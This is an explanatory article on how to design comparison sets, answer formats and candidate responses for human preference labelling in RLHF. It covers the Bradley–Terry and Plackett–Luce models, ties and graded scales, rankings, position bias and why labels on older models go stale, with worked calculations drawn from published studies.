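# Designing comparison sets and rater feedback for human preference labelling of AI outputs

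## What a preference label is and how a model learns from it

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt a person judged best. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers and train models on them, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They need it most for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check a sum, but it can't settle which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, an example Lambert uses in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. People also find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

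A rater is the person who judges the responses, and a comparison set is the group of responses a rater sees together, usually a pair. Companies publish little about how they run preference labelling. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. The pipelines that OpenAI and Meta described between 2020 and 2023 are therefore still among the fullest public accounts.

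### From the screen to the trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covers the whole process of learning from preference labels for one narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. In one of its examples, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. One model's summary has him going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model's summary includes the first date and the cycling. A rater given these two summaries on the OpenAI team's website would first write down what each seemed to mean, without seeing the post, and only then compare them on a nine-point scale.

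The stored record holds the prompt, both responses and the choice, and often more. The form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had a quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no fields, including one for invented facts. Little of this extra detail usually reaches the reward model. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that most developers reduce a graded answer to a chosen response and a rejected one. "Chosen" is relative, so when every response in the set is wrong, the chosen one is only less wrong than the rejected one.

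A reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The developers then use it to score new responses from the model they want to improve, and adjust that model towards higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever the model being improved drifted far from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained to imitate human summaries without a reward model.

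In that last stage, no person looks at the responses. Stiennon and colleagues scored a million summaries by machine in each main run, while the dataset of human comparisons they released has about 65,000 entries. The reward model can apply any pattern in the raters' choices, including shared mistakes, to text that nobody rated. Some developers don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes alongside the older pipeline, updates the response-writing model directly from the same pairs, but it uses the same formula for how people choose.

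### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

That formula goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Give each response a hidden score *s*. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The prediction depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

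The developer fits the scores by minimising the log-loss, which for one label is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is small when the reward model gives the rater's choice a high probability, and it grows quickly as that probability approaches zero.

| Score gap | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored response | Loss if the rater chose it | Loss if the rater chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
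| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 choose A. If the model scores A 0.2 higher than B, the average loss is about 0.65. A gap of 1 lowers it to 0.58, but a gap of 3 raises it to 0.86 because the 27 labels for B then add much more loss. The loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, so minimising it moves the gap towards the value that reproduces the raters' split.

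In practice, nobody pays 100 raters to judge one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, so their reward model had to learn the split between raters from many similar pairs.

### What the formula takes for granted

The first assumption is that each response has a hidden score, a single number that is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on which response it is compared with. This is a strong claim, because if A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C and win 88% of the time. Lambert doubts that raters behave like this, because their preferences shift during the work and with the framing of the question, are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and involve several qualities, such as tone, length and honesty, that the reward model combines into one number.

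The formula also treats rater errors as random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) makes this explicit by multiplying the score gap by a number representing the rater's attention. At 1 the rater follows the formula, and at 0 the rater chooses at random. At one half, a score gap of 1 gives the rater a 62% chance of picking the better response, instead of 73%. This carelessness makes the labels noisier, but raters still pick the better response more often than not.

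The fitting procedure can't separate a habit that most raters share from quality. The standard worry is that raters favor length. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries accounted for about a third of the advantage their largest feedback-trained model had over its counterpart trained only by imitation. The labels alone don't show whether this was a bias or a reasonable preference for summaries that cover more of the post.

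The word "error" is also ambiguous. A 73% split could mean that each rater picks A about three times in four, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. This covers both cases, as does the formula, but the difference matters when deciding whether to retrain the raters.

The last assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the set. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If people are as likely to choose "dog" as "cat", the assumption implies that adding "feline" cuts the share for "dog" from a half to a third. That share should stay at a half, because "feline" means the same as "cat".

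Their worked example has three responses to a prompt, which could be a question such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. A and B are detailed and nearly identical, and C is one short sentence. Sixty per cent of raters like detail and forty per cent like brevity. Choosing between A and C, raters split 60 to 40, so the odds favour A by 1.5 to 1. When B is added, the raters who like detail divide equally between A and B. The shares for A, B and C become 30, 30 and 40 per cent, and the odds of A against C fall to 0.75 to 1, even though no rater has changed their mind. Scores that reproduce the three-way choices must put C above A by 0.29, while scores that reproduce the two-way choices must put A above C by 0.41.

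Xu and colleagues then trained real reward models on this prompt, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The simulated raters chose a detailed response about 70% of the time in either format. With pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. With sets of four, three detailed and one short, it fell below 50%, worse than guessing, because the 70% was split among three detailed responses, giving each about 23%, against 30% for the short one. The experiment demonstrates a flaw in the arithmetic of the training, but since no people took part, it doesn't show how human raters react to seeing more responses at once. Xu and colleagues also say that the flaw is not pronounced when developers fit reward models to ordinary pairs, which is a good reason for pairs to be popular. A designer who shows more responses, or asks for a full ranking, has to handle the labels with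 more care.

### What "accuracy" can mean

It may be impossible to say whether the rater who preferred the summary with the bicycles was right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) acknowledges that such comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the outputs are similar. The researchers on that project agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four responses at random. These figures don't show who was mistaken, or whether anyone was. A label's accuracy can only be judged against a stated reference, and developers commonly use four.

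Some prompts have a known correct answer, and a designer can mix these in with the ordinary ones as golden questions. In the human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters saw the reference answer next to two anonymous responses and put correctness first. They could also declare a tie, or mark both as bad or impossible to judge. A known answer is the firmest of the four references, but it covers only the prompts for which developers need human preferences least, and it doesn't show which of two correct replies is clearer or kinder.

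*An expert's label.* Stiennon and colleagues defined a rater's accuracy as agreement with the researchers. On one subset, their raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Since the researchers agreed no more often among themselves, the 77% does not imply a 23% error rate. After the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the earlier disagreement was probably oversight, though some researchers may also have given way to others. Experts can also misread what a user wanted, a problem the InstructGPT researchers admit for their own raters, who did not write the prompts.

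Taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with Stiennon's researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if many of the mistakes were independent. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share, and it counts a rater with a consistent minority preference as wrong every time. Some teams keep only unanimous items. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, built a reference set from comparisons on which all three raters agreed. Accuracy on that set covers only the uncontested part of the data, and raters in that project agreed only 70% of the time about helpfulness, compared with 86% about harmlessness.

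A designer can compare a rater's label with the same rater's earlier label by showing items again later and counting how often the rater repeats the choice. This measure is called test–retest agreement. It needs no outside authority and leaves room for unusual tastes, but it misses any mistake that a rater makes consistently. For example, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and therefore judges the wrong quality in the same way each time.

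### Confidence and preference strength

Besides asking which response is better, many rating screens ask an extra question that can mix two quantities, confidence and preference strength. Confidence is how sure the rater is that the label is right. Preference strength is how much better the rater thinks the preferred response is.

How strongly a rater prefers a response can differ from how confident the rater is in that preference. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and two responses differ only in the dose, one being ten times the other. A rater with no medical training can see that one of them may be dangerous, so whichever is better is much better, but the rater can't tell which that is. An accurate report would be a very strong preference held with little more than 50% confidence. If two answers are identical except for a typing error in one, the rater can be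 nearly certain which is better, even though the difference is trivial.

Existing scales measure confidence, strength of preference, or a mix of the two. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters for confidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked for strength, from "much better" through "about the same". It tested its models only on the "much better" labels, because raters who returned after three days repeated those more often than the "slightly better" ones. In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models, the scale runs from "significantly better" to a last step that combines "negligibly better" and "unsure", so the rater with the two doses could justify choosing either end.

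Meta used these steps in training by adding a margin to the loss, so that pairs further up the scale needed a wider gap between their two scores. A dangerous pair whose rater was unsure would get the smallest margin. The safety reward model matched the raters' choices on 94% of safety comparisons in the top step and 55% in the bottom one. Because the model was measured against the raters' own labels, the low figure reflects both a weak model and doubtful labels.

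There is little evidence that including preference strength in the loss helps. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that using raters' stated strength improved on plain Bradley–Terry by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The Bradley–Terry score gap measures how lopsided the choices are, not how strong the preference is or how sure the rater is. Nearly everyone prefers the answer without the typing error, so labels on that pair imply a gap of about 3. Untrained raters split on the two doses, so labels on that pair imply a gap near zero. Training several reward models can partly recover the distinction between strength and certainty. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten on the same labels in different orders, then used the average gap to measure strength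 and the spread among the ten to measure uncertainty. But that spread reflects the models' uncertainty, and a rater's doubt is lost unless the rater was asked about it.

### The decisions, in order

Stiennon's team began by doing many comparisons themselves and arguing over the disagreements, and wrote the instructions for raters afterwards. It is a sensible order, because each later choice depends on what "better" is supposed to mean. A task designer has to decide:

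1. what raters should count as better, and which reference will serve to check them;
2. how many responses to show at once, and whether to ask for a choice, a tie, a strength, a confidence or some mixture;
3. which responses to compare, and how many close pairs to include, meaning pairs so similar in quality that raters split nearly evenly;
4. whether to add fillers, which complete the set though nobody wants their rank, and how closely these should resemble the other responses;
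5. how many golden questions to hide among the ordinary items;
6. what to tell raters about their answers, and how soon;
7. how to test the labels before training, for instance with repeated items or second raters;
8. whether to drop, down-weight or keep the labels that look unreliable.

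## How many responses to show and what to ask

The simplest rating screen shows two responses and asks which is better. A designer can also show more responses, offer more answers than "A" or "B", or ask for a score on one response at a time. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the choice between relative judgements and scores the largest decision in collecting preference data. Developers usually train on the relative judgements and keep scores as extra information.

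The table compares seven formats. For the larger sets it assumes four responses, which make six possible pairs.

| Format | What the record holds | What the rater does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two | One winner | Reads two, picks one | Whether the gap was trivial, or both were bad |
| Choice with "tie" or "both bad" | A winner, a tie or a rejection | Also decides whether the gap is worth reporting | Small preferences, if the rater overuses "tie" |
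| Graded scale | A winner and a strength | Also judges the size of the gap | Comparability, since raters use "slightly" differently |
| Best of four | The winner of three pairs | Reads four, picks one | The order of the other three |
| Best and worst of four | The winner of five pairs | Reads four, picks two | The order of the middle two |
| Full ranking of four | The winner of all six pairs | Reads four, sorts them | The distances between ranks |
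| Separate ratings | One score per response | Reads one, holds a scale in mind | Small differences, and comparability between raters |

### Ties, "both bad" and graded answers

A forced choice fits the Bradley–Terry model directly because the model has only two outcomes. But a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess looks like any other label in the data. A tie button avoids the guess, but the developer then has to decide what to do with the ties. Dropping them discards the information that two responses are about equally good. Counting a tie as half a win for each response keeps that information and pulls the two scores together.

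Raters also differ widely in how often they declare a tie. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen art experts compare pairs of Chinese paintings. Individual experts declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of their comparisons, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) omitted the tie option to stop raters from staying neutral. Lambert lists this NVIDIA dataset and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent public releases of human preference data. Raters first scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose among seven options, six of which ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no midpoint. The seventh was "Neither response is valid". Three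 to five raters judged most pairs.

Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons pick up differences too small to show in the scores, because the combined label still favoured one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. However, chance alone could produce much of that figure. The team combined the labels by averaging the three most similar ones and rounding to a whole number. If three raters chose at random between the two "slightly better" options, all three would match a quarter of the time, and the combined label would then favour one response. With four raters, at least three would match 62.5% of the time.

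Other evidence also suggests that slight preferences are unstable. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters picked the same side again for 73.9% of the pairs they had first labelled "much better" and 58.6% of those labelled "slightly better". The test included only ten raters and 75 comparisons in total.

Whether to offer a tie option depends partly on how many raters judge each pair. With several raters, the option adds little because a near-tie shows up as a split vote. But using several raters requires more labels per pair, and some pairs may be discarded. NVIDIA left 22% of its pairs out of training because their average rating rounded to zero, which could happen even when two raters called one response slightly better and a third preferred the other. With only one rater per pair, votes can't split, so a tie option is worth having.

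A rating of "both bad" means that both responses have low scores, whereas a tie means only that their scores are close. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so it cannot represent that both are low, and Wang and colleagues excluded "both bad" ratings from training. These ratings are still useful for finding prompts that the model answers badly.

A graded scale takes raters little extra effort, and the number of steps determines whether they can record a tie. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale used in early work at Anthropic, which has no tie option. Raters don't all interpret the steps the same way, so two raters who choose "slightly better" may be describing gaps of different sizes.

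### Scores compared with comparisons

When raters score each response separately, a developer can tell that a response rated 2 out of 5 is poor and can compare its score with those for other prompts. However, in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI researchers found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. Experiments on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful, so the team used those instead.

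Zhao and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of rating against pairwise comparison, using paintings instead of AI outputs. The same experts judged the same paintings in both formats, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. There were three categories of fifty paintings, with five experts for each category. The experts first scored each painting in their category from 1 to 5 on every quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, choosing A, B or a tie.

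The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had looked at reference paintings for each score beforehand, but they used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

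The comparisons also took about 108 expert-hours, against 7 for the ratings. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one score per quality, so an expert's slips were more likely to average out in the ranking from comparisons. To make the test more even, Zhao and colleagues also converted each expert's scores into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the results came from their scores. This test is still imperfect, because scores spread evenly over a five-point scale would tie about 18% of all pairs among fifty paintings, and a tie from one expert counts as disagreement with a win from another. The experts had also already seen every painting before comparing them.

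The advantage of comparisons may be smaller in training than in agreement statistics. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on their scores and on their preferences, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 items in which the reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

| Training labels | Accuracy on RewardBench |
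|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with stronger ones counting for more | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

With fewer than 3,000 test items, gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. The scores did at least as well as the preferences, and using both did slightly better. But the two kinds of label were not independent. Raters compared the two responses just after scoring them, and probably wanted their preferences to be consistent with their scores. This may partly explain the high correlation (0.90) between the preferences and the differences in helpfulness scores.

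Scores are a poor substitute for direct comparisons when a developer wants preference pairs. Wang and colleagues converted score differences into preference labels, and the resulting reward models were disappointing. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is preferable.

### What a ranking yields

Larger sets look efficient because the number of pairs grows quickly. Ranking *k* responses gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking 4 responses gives 6 pairs and ranking 9 gives 36.

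The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are not independent evidence, because the eight judgements between neighbours determine the other 28. One mistake can therefore produce several wrong labels. If the rater misreads the best response and ranks it last, eight of the 36 labels are wrong. In a set of four, the same mistake makes three of the six labels wrong.

A ranking also can't record a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Labelling each of the six pairs among four responses separately can produce 64 patterns, of which only 24 correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a circle, from which the developer could have learned that the rater was careless or torn between two qualities. The loss may be small in practice. Zhao and colleagues found circles in between 0.1% and 4.5% of each expert's triples of paintings.

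OpenAI encountered this dependence in 2022 while training InstructGPT. The researchers had raters rank four to nine responses per prompt to speed up collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that they first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the particular responses it had seen and predicting new labels less well. Every response in a set of nine appeared in eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on it eight times.

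They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the losses:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of ln P(preferred response beats the other)

Here P is the Bradley–Terry probability. The reward model now scored each response only once, which saved computing time, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating the training. Without averaging, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

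*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) analyses theoretically how many rankings a developer needs to learn people's preferences to a given accuracy. Under its assumptions, that number is roughly inversely proportional to *k*, the number of responses in each ranking. A ranking of nine responses is therefore about 2.25 times as informative as a ranking of four, although it contains six times as many pairs. This suggests that averaging over its pairs gives a ranking of nine somewhat too little weight, while counting every pair separately gives it far too much.

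### The Plackett–Luce model

A developer can also fit the ranking as a whole. The Plackett–Luce model treats it as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses with hidden scores *s*, the probability of the order A, B, C is:

P(A, B, C) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C)) × e^s(B) / (e^s(B) + e^s(C))

Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086. The chance that A comes first is 2.718 / 4.086 = 0.665. The chance that B then beats C is 1 / 1.368 = 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49, while the reverse order has probability 0.02.

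With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. Treating the three pairs as independent Bradley–Terry labels gives a slightly different answer, 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.47. It also gives the two circular results a combined probability of 0.13, even though a ranking can't be circular.

If the rater picks only the best response, the model uses only the first fraction. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained this way on its sets of four responses.

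Plackett–Luce assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which can skew its estimates when a set contains near-duplicates. In the earlier example of two nearly identical detailed responses and one short one, 60% of raters like detail. If all the raters rank the three responses, each detailed response finishes above the short one 60% of the time. Splitting the rankings into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry reproduces that 60%. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the full rankings gives 67%, and fitting it to the first choices alone puts the short response ahead, as before. If raters will read the whole set anyway, this is a good reason to collect the full order and split it into pairs for training.

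### Time, set size and fatigue

Raters spend most of their time reading and understanding, not answering the question. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds to rate an image caption, and comparing captions was not clearly faster. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers rated two charts in turn, then chose one or called them equal, which took 148 seconds per pair on average. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters comparing long answers to deliberately difficult questions took 419 seconds just to choose A or B.

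Extra questions about the same responses therefore add fairly little time. When the raters of the long answers also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. An AI model then rewrote the disliked passages, which turned each comparison into about ten training pairs. These pairs overlap even more than those from a ranking, and their labels are all correct only if every rewrite was an improvement.

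Reading time is also the main argument for larger sets, because the rater reads the prompt once for all the responses. Suppose the prompt takes a minute to read and so does each response. A pair then takes three minutes and a set of four takes five, ignoring the time spent deciding. In half an hour, a rater could judge ten pairs from ten prompts, or rank four responses for each of six prompts. The rankings give 36 pairs instead of 10 but cover fewer prompts. If the prompt takes ten minutes to read, perhaps because it includes a long contract, the larger set is a much better use of the rater's time, since a pair takes twelve minutes and a set of four only fourteen.

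People can keep only so many responses in mind, but experiments that vary the set size for AI outputs are hard to find, so the available evidence is indirect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four, which is hard to compare with results for pairs because chance agreement is 25% instead of 50%. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time on sets of four to nine. This is close to the 73% among Stiennon's researchers, who judged pairs, so large sets didn't obviously ruin the labels. However, the tasks were different, and an overall average could hide unreliable choices in the middle of long rankings.

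Evidence on fatigue is weaker still. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that raters took 45 seconds to make a forced choice and 53 seconds to use a five-point scale. Quality reportedly fell by 0.08 an hour with the forced choice and 0.06 with the scale. Each group had only five raters, and Du gives no error bars and doesn't clearly define quality. A third format, which Du invented, came out best on every measure. These numbers are too weak to guide a design. A team that records when each label was made can check whether agreement drops late in a session.

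### Position on the screen

Raters may favour a response because of where it appears. In NVIDIA's data, the second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Most of the gap came from "slightly better" labels (18.5% against 14.8%), as one would expect if position matters most when the responses are close. But the gap could also arise if stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Either explanation would fit the helpfulness scores, which were higher for the second response in 39.3% of pairs and for the first in 33.9%.

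The painting experts chose the work labelled A between 52.8% and 70% of the time. They may have tended to favour one side, or the better painting may have been labelled A more often. Only randomising the order, or showing the same pairs in both orders, can distinguish between these explanations.

Randomising the order of responses stops a rater's habit of favouring one position from favouring one model, though the habit remains. Suppose a rater picks the second response without thinking in 10% of comparisons and otherwise prefers A to B 73% of the time. A wins 76% of the time if it is always shown second, 66% if it is always shown first, and 71% if the order is random. With a random order, the habit acts as noise and shrinks the apparent score gap from 1 to about 0.9. In larger sets, every response should likewise be equally likely to appear in each position. Storing the position with the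 label lets the developer measure the effect later.

### Which format suits which purpose

For training a general reward model, a sensible default is to show raters two responses and ask how much better one is than the other. Using pairs spreads the raters' reading over many prompts, and the developer can always reduce a graded answer to a plain choice. A "both bad" option is worth adding for difficult prompts.

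Rankings make more sense when the prompt takes a long time to understand. Four responses are easier to justify than nine, because most of the extra pairs in a ranking of nine repeat information the developer already has. If sorting four responses is too slow, raters can pick only the best and the worst, which still settles five of the six pairs.

Rating each response separately suits questions about an absolute standard, such as whether a response is good enough to release. Comparisons can't answer such questions, since the better of two responses may still be unacceptable. Ratings can also set the scale for ranking by comparison. Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points, and placed the rest by comparison.

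Choosing the best few items from a large pool calls for both ratings and comparisons, because most random pairs would contain items with no chance of being chosen. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) simulated an adaptive method that chooses each question based on the answers so far. It mostly used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at first, then shifted towards comparisons between items near the cut-off. They assumed that ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and that a comparison cost two or three times as much as a rating. With ratings alone, the chosen items fell short of the true best by 1.3 to 16 times as much as with the adaptive method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the adaptive method when they cost twice as much as a rating, but their results worsened more when they cost three times as much. Spending half the budget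 on ratings and the rest on comparisons did worse than the adaptive method in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29%.

No people took part in those simulations, so the right mixture depends on how long each format takes real raters. The painting experts typically spent 12 to 46 seconds scoring a painting and 21 to 28 seconds comparing two, a much smaller difference than Goldberger and Rudi assumed. A designer could time both formats in a short pilot to find out whether the ratings are worth including.

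Sometimes the aim is to find the one response that suits a particular user. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) start with a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and ask the user to compare a few pairs, choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Their method treats every answer as correct, which lets it narrow the pool quickly, but a careless answer can rule out the response the user would have liked best.

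## Which responses to put in front of the rater

A reward model learns only from differences between the responses that raters compare. If both responses to a history question give the same wrong date, no label on that pair can teach the model that the date is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that labels become noisy and expensive when the pairs are too similar. But very different responses aren't always better, so the designer has to decide how far apart in quality the responses should be, as well as where they come from.

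### Where the candidates come from

The responses usually come from the model being trained. The developer samples it several times on each prompt, with enough randomness for the responses to differ. Raters then judge mistakes this model actually makes, and the reward model is trained on the kind of text it will later have to score. However, samples from one model can all share a flaw. For example, if none of them includes a clarifying question, raters can't reward one.

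Other models can supply the missing behaviour, but their responses also differ in ways that have little to do with quality. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts. Two responses from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and two from different models by 1,511. The average difference in the use of headings was five times as large between models as within one. A rater who picks the response with headings may like the headings, the length or the content, and the label doesn't show which.

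Pairing a strong model with a weak one can even replace the rater. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) tested a recipe called DeltaQwen, which always labels a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one's. Language models trained directly on these pairs with DPO did well. But reward models trained on them gained only 0.100 over the base model on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 0.278 for random pairs drawn from 30 models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models.

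Human-written responses can be better than anything the current model produces. They also differ from machine text in many small ways, so the reward model may learn to recognise human prose, which doesn't help it rank two machine-written answers.

Editing gives the most control because a developer can change one fact in a response and leave the rest alone. A label on the pair can then only be about that fact. Changing the prompt takes less work and produces a similar pair. Lambert asked GPT-4.5-Preview for a short goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g", and then for one without that rule. If a developer pairs both poems with the stricter prompt, the first is the better response and nobody needs to label the pair. But Lambert also thought the second was the weaker poem, so this pair doesn't isolate the rule.

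The candidate pool also affects the size of the score gaps. The recipe for UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the best of four responses with one of the other three, chosen at random. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that with best-of-N data, the learned score gap between two responses grows with the number of candidates, and grows faster when more candidates fall between the two in quality.

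A simplified case shows why. Suppose a developer pairs the best of *N* candidates with a separate random one. If response A beats 90% of the pool and B beats 60%, the fitted gap between them is (*N* − 1) × ln(0.9 / 0.6), which is 1.2 with four candidates and 2.8 with eight. In a weaker pool, where A beats 98% and B beats 95%, the gap is less than 0.1 with four candidates, even though the raters' opinion of A and B is the same in all three cases.

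### Why labels on an old model go stale

As a model improves, it stops producing the kind of responses that raters judged. Suppose an early model writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and raters usually prefer the longer ones because the short ones leave things out. A reward model trained on these labels gives longer answers higher scores. After a few rounds of training, the model writes 600-word answers, but raters have never compared a 600-word answer with a 300-word one. The old labels about incomplete answers are also of little use, because the model now rarely leaves anything out.

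The Bradley–Terry model determines the gap between two responses' scores only if comparisons connect them, directly or through a chain. If raters compare old responses only with old ones and new responses only with new ones, the labels don't determine how the old scores relate to the new ones. In practice, a reward model connects the two groups through the features they share, but the connection can be weak.

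*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measured this connection between public datasets. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested them on UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had fairly large score gaps but weak connections to the test responses, and the models trained on them did worse than the one trained on SHP. This supports the case for fresh responses only indirectly, because the datasets differed in much more than the age of the model.

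There is little direct evidence that responses need to come from the current family of models. Lambert calls this need "not well documented" and points mainly to what companies do. Meta, for example, collected the labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Contracts make it hard to keep the responses up to date. In the typical contract he describes, labels arrive in weekly batches for six weeks, and a team whose model isn't improving may have to keep buying labels for responses it has little confidence in.

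Earlier versions of the model are still a useful source of responses. Pairing some old responses with new ones puts both sets of scores on the same scale and shows whether the last round of training improved the answers.

### How far apart the responses should be

If *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability that the rater prefers the better response, then *p*(1 − *p*) is the Fisher information, a measure of how much information each label provides about the score gap. After *n* labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)). The last column of the table gives the number of labels at which the gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for saying which response is better.

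| Score gap | *p* | Information per label | Standard error after 100 labels | Labels needed to tell which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | Neither is better |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.20 | About 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | About 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 | About 10 |

Close pairs look best in the third column because each label on them gives more information about the size of the gap between the two responses. One label on an evenly matched pair gives as much of this information as five and a half labels on a pair with a gap of 3, where the rater's choice is nearly certain in advance. But finding out which response is better takes far more labels when the two are close.

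Developers rarely label one pair 400 times. They rely on the reward model to combine evidence from many pairs with similar features, which changes what makes a close pair useful. If one response is warmer, the other is more accurate, and raters like them about equally, a label on that pair helps show how raters weigh warmth against accuracy. If two responses differ only by a comma, *p*(1 − *p*) is again 0.25, but the label reveals almost nothing, because the full formula multiplies *p*(1 − *p*) by the squared difference between the responses' features, which is close to zero for near-duplicates.

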